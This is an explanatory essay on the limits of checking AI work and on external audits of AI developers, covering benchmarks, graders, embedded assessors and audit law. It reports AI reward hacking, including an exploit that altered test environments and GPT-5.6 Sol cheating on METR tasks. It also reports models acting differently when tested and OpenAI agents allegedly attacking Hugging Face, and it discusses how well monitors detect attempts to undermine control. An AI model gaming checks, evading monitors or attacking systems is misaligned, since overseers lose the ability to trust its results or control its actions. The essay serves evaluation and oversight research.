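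| Research finding | Other researchers rerun the analysis or repeat the study | The result can be reproduced | Whether the interpretation is right and the question worth asking |
| Advice or strategy | Experts read it | These experts found no serious fault | Whether it would work, and whether something else would work better |

Formal proofs are the easiest of these to mark. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, has a set of 68 problems called *FrontierMath Erdős*, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Each problem is stated in Lean, and the AI has to supply a complete proof or disproof in the same language, so nobody has to read the proof to mark it.

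*Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of AI research output: proofs that a proof assistant can check, proofs in ordinary language that need reviewers, and programs that an AI improves by keeping whatever raises a score. Kulkarni's own system writes proofs in ordinary language and has a panel of AI reviewers criticise them. This improves the proofs but cannot guarantee that they are right.

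A reader can check a source in minutes, and often should. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which legal research tools gave false information in 17–34% of queries, even though they looked up documents before answering. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for it, but she has more trouble spotting an argument that gives five real cases the wrong weight, because no document states how much weight each one deserves.

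Probability forecasts can be checked only in large numbers. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and the day is dry, the forecast may still have been reasonable. If it gives 70% on a hundred days, about 70 of them should be wet. A minister who asks a model whether sanctions will start a war can check the answer against only one outcome, perhaps years later, and a good record on the weather is little evidence that the model can forecast wars.

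### Training on automatic checks

Developers also use automatic checks to train models, through a form of reinforcement learning:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times.
2. A program marks each attempt, for example by running tests or comparing the final answer with a key.
3. The developer's software adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.
4. The process repeats with many other problems.

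A program can mark a huge number of attempts overnight by the same standard. An expert who needs an hour to assess a strategy memo can mark about 2,000 a year, and a second expert might disagree with many of the marks.

An automatic check also helps after training. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99.4%. A reliable check lets the user pick out a correct answer, which she would otherwise have no easy way to do.

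Progress on checkable tasks has been very fast. On one set of programming problems, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Nobody can measure progress in strategic advice the same way, so it is hard to say how much slower it has been. Part of the apparent gap may come from the lack of a good measure.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Veritas* that systems that improve their own code also depend on checks, because a check decides which version to keep. If the check has a flaw, the system learns to exploit it. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and it is a case of Goodhart's law. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three popular programming tests without solving any problems. The submitted code could alter the environment in which the tests ran, and the marking program accepted whatever result came back.

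Most tasks that people bring to an AI have no ready-made check. Zhang and colleagues had AI write a check for each task without seeing a correct solution. On four sets of tasks, agreement between these checks and the official verdicts ranged from 0.47 to 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If half of the attempts deserved to pass, this would mean agreement on 73% to 89% of them. The checks that worked at all mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions. That is safer than passing wrong ones, but training a model on such checks would discourage it from producing many correct solutions.

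### Errors in the tests

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing models. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from bug reports and similar requests in 12 open-source software projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the developers' fix, and has to change the code. A program then runs hidden tests that came with the developers' fix.

The developers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject other correct ones. In one case, the original fix added a function called "get_annotation". The tests load that function by name, but the bug report never mentions it, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Another bug report describes one bug, but its tests also cover two others.

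In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 made up 16% of the 500, so a model that fixed every bug correctly might still have scored only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

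Some models passed flawed tests because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one official fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code. Above a certain level, a higher score may mainly have reflected better recall.

OpenAI's way of choosing problems worked well for finding tests that are too strict but poorly for finding tests that are too lenient, because models usually pass lenient tests. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate review in which 26 of the 500 problems had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

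OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 because it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public problems were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of the 731 problems to be broken, and engineers judged 249 to be. The highest-scoring model had passed 80.3% of the problems. By that estimate, even if it solved every sound problem, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed requirements that the problem left out, remembered the official fix or benefited from lenient tests.

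Answer keys in mathematics have errors too. Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark consists of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a program compares each answer with the official one. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose but the rankings stayed similar. The errors therefore affected estimates of what models could do more than comparisons between models.

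### Code that passes but that nobody would accept

A fix can pass its tests and still be unwelcome. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench to review 296 fixes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR (2026) therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% would give a score of 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests.

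The maintainers often rejected fixes for poor style, which tests are not designed to detect. But they rejected other fixes for breaking unrelated code or not solving the problem. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had similarly found that, on 18 tasks, models often wrote working code that the projects could not use without further changes.

METR warns that its result does not show what the models can do. Each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. All five models also date from 2025 or earlier. The maintainers are an imperfect standard too, since they would have turned down nearly a third of the fixes that their own projects had accepted.

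### One model with three scores

METR also estimates how long a task an AI model can handle. It gives the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and works out the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, called its time horizon. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating (breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it) than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. For this reason, METR does not treat the result as a firm measurement (METR, 2026).

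The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts. R&D World gives the three results.

| Attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those attempts are left out and 80% if cheating counts as success. Under the first rule these tasks are too long for the model, and under the other two they are not. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating attempts also threw away data from some of the most informative tasks.

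METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know how often the model will do the work properly. It makes less sense for someone worried about dangerous abilities, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a score achieved without cheating may not predict performance in ordinary use.

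### Model graders and rubrics

Nobody can write a simple test for an essay or a financial report, so developers often use a model grader, an AI model that judges AI output. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time, while the human judges agreed with one another 81% of the time. Researchers have also found that graders tend to favor longer answers and answers by the same model, and may change their choice when the order of the answers is reversed.

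A rubric makes the grader's task more definite by splitting it into separate requirements. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI assistant to track her February spending and update a report on her savings for a house. The assistant replies that it has updated the report. One of the rubric's 30 requirements is that the report's total for Amazon match her account data. The report gives $1,147, but the account data show $1,832.48, and a grader that reads only the assistant's reply cannot discover the discrepancy.

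Sanayei and colleagues built a verifier that looks for evidence first:

1. An AI investigator searches the saved files and the log of what the assistant did.
2. It submits each finding together with the exact location of the evidence.
3. A separate checker fetches that evidence and rejects the finding if the evidence does not support it.
4. The verifier marks a requirement as met only if the accepted findings are enough to show it.

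An auditor who writes to a bank herself follows the same principle.

The verifier's verdicts differed from those of human markers on only 65 of 2,586 requirements. Of these differences, 62 were about how to interpret the requirement, not about the facts. Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in copies of completed tasks. Their verifier caught 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean copies. A grader given only the assistant's reply caught 51% and raised a false alarm on 68%, so it flagged clean copies at a higher rate than faulty ones. When the same grader was also given the log, it caught 84% and raised a false alarm on 13%.

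Most of the benefit seems to come from looking at the evidence in the log. Hiding the log lowered the verifier's accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed faults with false alarms, by 0.15. Switching off the separate check on each finding lowered it by only 0.03.

These results may overstate how well the verifier works. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which designed both the verifier and these two tests, and one AI model did all the tasks. A rubric also has its own fidelity gap, since a report could meet all 30 requirements without helping the user decide whether she can afford a house.

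### Why agreement between checkers can mislead

Using several graders helps only as far as they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three graders misses 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 0.1% of errors get past all three. But if 5% of errors are of a kind that fools every grader, at least 5% get past all three, fifty times as many. Adding more graders would not bring the figure below 5%.

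In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with programs written by separate programmers, more than one program failed on 1,255 of a million inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently.

AI models probably have more in common than those programmers did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models used as graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled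 their own.

Asking one model the same question many times and taking the most common answer catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next. But as Liu and colleagues argue, if the model learned a mistake in training, every attempt will repeat it, and the agreement will look like confidence.

Two checkers catch more errors together if they look at different evidence. For example, a proof assistant can check the steps of a proof while a mathematician checks that it proves the intended theorem, and neither is likely to repeat the other's mistake. Developers can also measure graders' shared blind spots by planting errors, as the BMJ did with its reviewers, and counting how many no grader catches.

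### The cost of human review

People are still the last check on most AI work, and they read slowly. The engineers in OpenAI's two audits had to write at least 2,250 reviews to cover 424 problems. The problems were fairly small and had known solutions. In METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified, the official fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average.

When AI produces work faster than people can review it, they have to leave some of it unused or review it less carefully. Suppose an AI writes 60 changes to a program each day, six of them faulty, and the team has time to review 20 properly. Reviewers catch 80% of the faults in the changes they review properly, but only 40% if they rush through all 60.

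| | 20 careful reviews | 60 quick reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes among those reviewed | 2 | 6 |
| Faults caught | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Changes accepted | 18.4 | 57.6 |
| Faulty changes accepted | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The quick reviewers accept three times as many changes but nine times as many faults. A manager who counted only accepted changes would prefer the quick reviewers.

Open-ended research takes even more expert attention to check. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in which AI agents tried to answer research questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but they suggest that an agent can complete every step of a project without reaching a result experts accept. In both cases, the people best able to recognise this had already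 worked on the same question.

*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) describes the same difference in university mathematics, where some checks take little effort and others take nearly as much skill as doing the work. If an AI claims that the integral of *xe*<sup>*x*</sup> is (*x* − 1)*e*<sup>*x*</sup>, a student can differentiate the answer, get *xe*<sup>*x*</sup> back and be certain. If it supplies a mathematical model of an epidemic, she has to judge whether the assumptions are realistic, which requires knowing how to build such a model.

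The time it takes to check an AI's answers limits how much time the AI can save. Suppose a task takes *T* hours to do by hand and *V* hours to check, and the AI gets it right with probability *p*. A user who checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones herself spends *V* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours on average. She saves time only if *V* is less than *pT*. If an AI is right 80% of the time on a ten-hour task, checking has to take less than eight hours for her to save time. If checking takes as long as doing the work, even a perfect AI saves her no time unless she stops checking.

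Osano recommends that students learn to do a kind of work before handing it to an AI, and hand over only what they can check. Otherwise they may never gain the skill to supervise the AI. Osano accepts that calculators did not ruin mathematical education, but thinks this was because they do only a narrow range of tasks and students still had to do the rest. The worry seems reasonable, though it rests mainly on theories of learning, not direct evidence about AI. Osano leaves open whether students need to do the work first or whether this only reflects how people have taught mathematics so far.

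Reviewers can save time by checking criticisms instead of whole answers. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models set one another mathematics problems and look for errors in the answers. A critic must point to something specific, such as a step that does not follow. Other models judge the criticism, and people decide only when those models disagree. The method is related to AI debate and relies on the same hope that an error is easier to show than to find.

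Kulkarni reports that an AI system found a flaw in a published method for releasing private data and proved it with a counterexample involving only three items, which a reader can check without repeating the search. But Marro and colleagues admit that an answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, since the critics may have missed the error. They also note that testing answers by criticism suits subjects where mistakes leave this kind of evidence, and that mistakes in many questions of judgement don't.

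### Whether better models can check themselves

Many developers expect better models to solve much of this problem. OpenAI argues that its models now make it practical to inspect tests and solutions in far more detail than before. The FrontierMath benchmark supports this view, because expert mathematicians had already vetted it when an AI-assisted review led to corrections. If models keep improving, they should find more errors in one another's work and their own.

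Liu and colleagues object that self-checking measures only whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are true. They cite studies in which models often did worse after trying to correct their own reasoning without outside help. Those studies date from 2024 and earlier, so they may be weak evidence about current models. The objection is also weaker when a model can run code or look something up, because it then has outside evidence.

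Two other objections would remain even if the models improved. If developers reward a model for satisfying a grader, it may learn to do so in ways that don't improve the work, and a more capable model will be better at finding those ways. Also, nearly all the disagreements between Sanayei's verifier and people were about what a requirement meant. A more capable model might better predict what people want, but if a requirement really is ambiguous, the person who wrote it would still have to say what it means.

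Better models will probably help most when they produce evidence that someone else can easily check. A model's verdict that a sanctions plan is sound gives an official only one more opinion, but she can make a telephone call to check a claim that the plan depends on a disused port.

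## Outside auditors for AI developers

An official can't easily check a developer's claim that its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon, because most of the evidence is inside the company, which also has a financial interest in the answer. Some AI developers have therefore begun to let outsiders examine their safety work, much as other companies let auditors examine their accounts.

### What an outsider can examine

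Testers can most easily examine a model's behaviour, by giving it questions and tasks and studying what it does. If it writes a working attack on a computer system, they have proved that it can. A clean result supports only a narrow claim, such as that testers found no dangerous ability in three weeks of trying. They often get less time than that. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give the non-profit SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model's biology skills before release, and SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, says 20 business days are often necessary.

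Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model misses a lot even when evaluators have enough time. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. It may also recognise a test and behave differently.

An outside auditor can examine the company's procedures too. If company policy forbids releasing a model until the security team has signed a form, the auditor can find the form and ask the team how it reached its decision. This shows that the company followed its policy, but the team may still have been wrong.

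Investigating an incident can show in detail how something went wrong, but only in that case. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A full account of that attack would not explain the other 79 alleged incidents.

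A safety case brings different kinds of evidence together. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo plans to test at OpenAI, and they could form part of one:

1. Training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control.
2. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not produce it.
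3. Models have not attempted it while working inside the company.
4. If a model reasoned about doing it, the company could detect that reasoning.

The third claim is the weakest part of the argument because it depends on how well the company can detect attempts. If its monitors catch 90% of attempts and have found none, there were probably no more than one or two, since the monitors would miss both of two attempts only 1% of the time. If they catch only 1%, they would miss all of a hundred attempts 37% of the time. Testers can estimate the detection rate by planting attempts in the records, but real attempts may be better hidden.

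None of this evidence can prove that a model will be safe in future. The developer may retrain it or give it new tools, and customers may use it in ways nobody tested. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change.

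### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit would know how much the auditor had taken on trust.

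| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training records; records of safety decisions; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
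| 3. High | Several years | Everything inside every model; training data; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a company secretly trains a more dangerous model than the one it shows its auditors. An auditor at level 1 or 2 would probably never find out. At level 3, she could add up the computing used in all declared training runs and compare it with the total the company's chips performed. The auditors of the Kingston Cotton Mill could have caught its manager with the same kind of calculation. At level 4, she would also check whether anyone had tampered with the chips. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need that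 much certainty to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, though level 3 might be by early 2027 with enough investment.

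The levels describe how hard auditors look, not how much they find. Researchers could measure how much auditors find by hiding faults in a model and giving teams different amounts of access to it, much as the BMJ planted errors to test its reviewers.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside examiner with ongoing access inside an AI company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such assessors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

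Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture to evaluate the safety of its AI from inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's", which would let assessors watch models in training, follow decisions and speak to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

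Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Congress reached a similar view about financial auditors after Enron. This doesn't show that Accenture will be lenient, but outsiders can't easily rule it out.

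OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
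| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid, with OpenAI covering computing costs |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for the use of OpenAI's researchers |

These assessors have much less freedom than employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

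OpenAI also has some control over what Apollo and Transluce publish. If an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that her team skipped a test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

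OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, said the company was quietly abandoning Altman's promise. Korbak may have a grievance, but Transluce, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, another gap that thezvi points out.

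OpenAI's most useful concession may be to let Apollo and Transluce publicly explain how its restrictions affected their conclusions. A financial auditor can similarly decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. Apollo seems to have used this permission already. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training", which might leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions. Investors would probably sell shares in a company whose auditor complained like this, but it is less clear that an AI developer would suffer.

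### Depending on access instead of fees

Outside investigators can depend heavily on a company without taking its money, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit conducted it. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back for a total of six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

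METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, so presumably OpenAI did not pay for this work. But METR gets free use of the companies' models and early access to unreleased ones, and it acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close friends or relatives at AI companies. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about testing GPT-5.6 Sol. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep AI companies happy so that the companies keep working with them.

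### What the law requires

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. Neither law seems to require developers to hire an auditor.

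On 18 November a panel of four experts appointed by Newsom recommended that California go further by setting safety standards and making developers undergo independent testing throughout training and use. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those who were not independent or competent enough. CalMatters reports that the panel also wants the state to consider assigning auditors to developers, and to fund a public computing service with a surcharge on audit fees. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. These are proposals, and legislators cannot introduce bills on them until the legislature returns on 7 December.

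Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them, according to NPR. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would require testing nationwide.

On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House, promising among other things to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of keeping that promise. The accord is voluntary, so a company that chose a friendly auditor and showed it very little would not break the law.

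### How AI audit compares with financial audit

| | Financial audit | Audit of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Detailed rules for accounts and for auditors | None for access or reporting, apart from voluntary ones such as AEF-1 |
| Access | The auditor can refuse an opinion if the company withholds evidence | The developer decides, assessor by assessor |
| Who pays | The company | Sometimes the developer, sometimes the assessor's own funders |
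| Liability | Regulators can fine auditors or bar them from new work | Largely unsettled |
| Stability of what the auditor examines | Last year's figures stay the same | The developer may change the model within days |
| Whether errors come to light | Often, when the money runs out, though many frauds stay hidden | Only if something goes wrong and someone traces the cause |

Without an agreed standard, it is hard to hold AI auditors responsible for poor work. After Wirecard collapsed, people could fault EY for not writing to a bank, because auditors had long agreed that they should. Nobody can say as confidently whether six days at OpenAI was enough.

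Auditors also improve by learning when they were wrong, but auditors of AI models may not get this feedback. If an auditor approves a model that can help design a weapon, the mistake may stay hidden for years because nobody tries to use the model that way. If the auditor wrongly declares a model dangerous and the developer shelves it, nobody will find out that it was safe.

### The argument over private verifiers

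Some researchers want governments to license private companies to do most of this checking. Gillian Hadfield, who served on California's panel, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version in 2023. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, supports a similar one. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, summarises how it would work:

1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a limit on some kind of harm.
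2. It licenses private verifiers to check whether developers achieve them.
3. A developer that chooses to take part must get a certificate from one of these verifiers, and in return has some protection from lawsuits.
4. A verifier whose certificates prove unreliable can lose its licence.

Supporters hope that verifiers would compete to invent better tests, and would hire experts and respond to new technology faster than a government could. Freedman also thinks the arrangement would keep technical findings separate from political decisions about what to allow. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also penalise developers, a power that Fathom's version leaves out.

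Scholl replies that verifiers would compete mainly to be quick, cheap and lenient, because developers choose their own verifiers. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer and has a 50% chance of losing that client if its audit is strict. Being strict then costs it $1 million on average. If a lenient audit has a 2% chance of leading to a disaster that makes the verifier lose a licence worth $20 million, being lenient costs only $400,000 on average. Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before 2008, which also had government approval.

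Customers don't always prefer a strict auditor. A building's buyer wants it to meet the fire code because she could lose it in a fire. A company that buys an AI system may care more about features than safety, since most of the harm from a serious failure could fall on other people. Insurers have more reason to want strict audits if they have to pay for the harm, and Brundage expects them to demand audits. But some already exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and none could pay for a large enough disaster.

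Scholl's objection seems right about any system in which developers choose their own verifiers. The threat of losing a licence disciplines verifiers only if failures are frequent enough to expose the bad ones and small enough for society to survive. Partial protection from lawsuits makes the problem worse, because a developer certified by a lenient verifier would also face less liability.

### Whether the state should assign auditors

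If the state assigned auditors, a strict auditor would no longer risk losing a client, and even a small chance of losing its licence would give it a reason to be careful. Experience in other markets supports this. Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings once borrowers started paying for them, and auditors in Gujarat reported far more truthfully when researchers assigned them at random and a central fund paid them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Anthropic also supports pooled funding.

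Scholl points out that assigning auditors at random would remove the competition that was supposed to produce better tests. The state could restore some of that competition by paying more for accurate work, as in Gujarat, where engineers could check auditors' readings by repeating them. A regulator of AI auditors would have to create test cases with known answers, perhaps by asking a developer to build a model with a hidden flaw, but auditors who found planted flaws might still miss those that arose naturally.

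Assigning auditors at random would also be harder in such a small field. The Gujarat experiment had hundreds of factories, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and Freedman estimates that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate it. If only three of those organisations know enough about biological weapons, developers will soon learn which ones they are likely to get. Auditors' staff may also hope to work for a developer later. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, though this would make experts even scarcer.

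An auditor whom the state had chosen and paid would still learn little about an AI company if she could meet only approved staff and read none of their messages. Giving auditors a legal right to see records and interview employees therefore seems at least as important as deciding who appoints them. However, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law.

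### Problems that independence cannot solve

Even a fully independent auditor would have to use today's tests, and many of them have been found to contain serious errors. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that results get less reliable when many agents work together. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, said afterwards that the field lacks good ways to understand what such groups of agents are doing.

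A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could mislead both an honest auditor and an honest developer. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Researchers caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating by driving its cars on ordinary roads. The closest equivalent for AI is to study records of what models do during real work, which Apollo planned to do at OpenAI if it got access. We can also learn something from existing tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

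Better measurement would not let an auditor decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Even if she could establish that the model had a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster, a government would still have to decide whether the model's benefits justified that risk, and whether the people who might suffer had any say in it.
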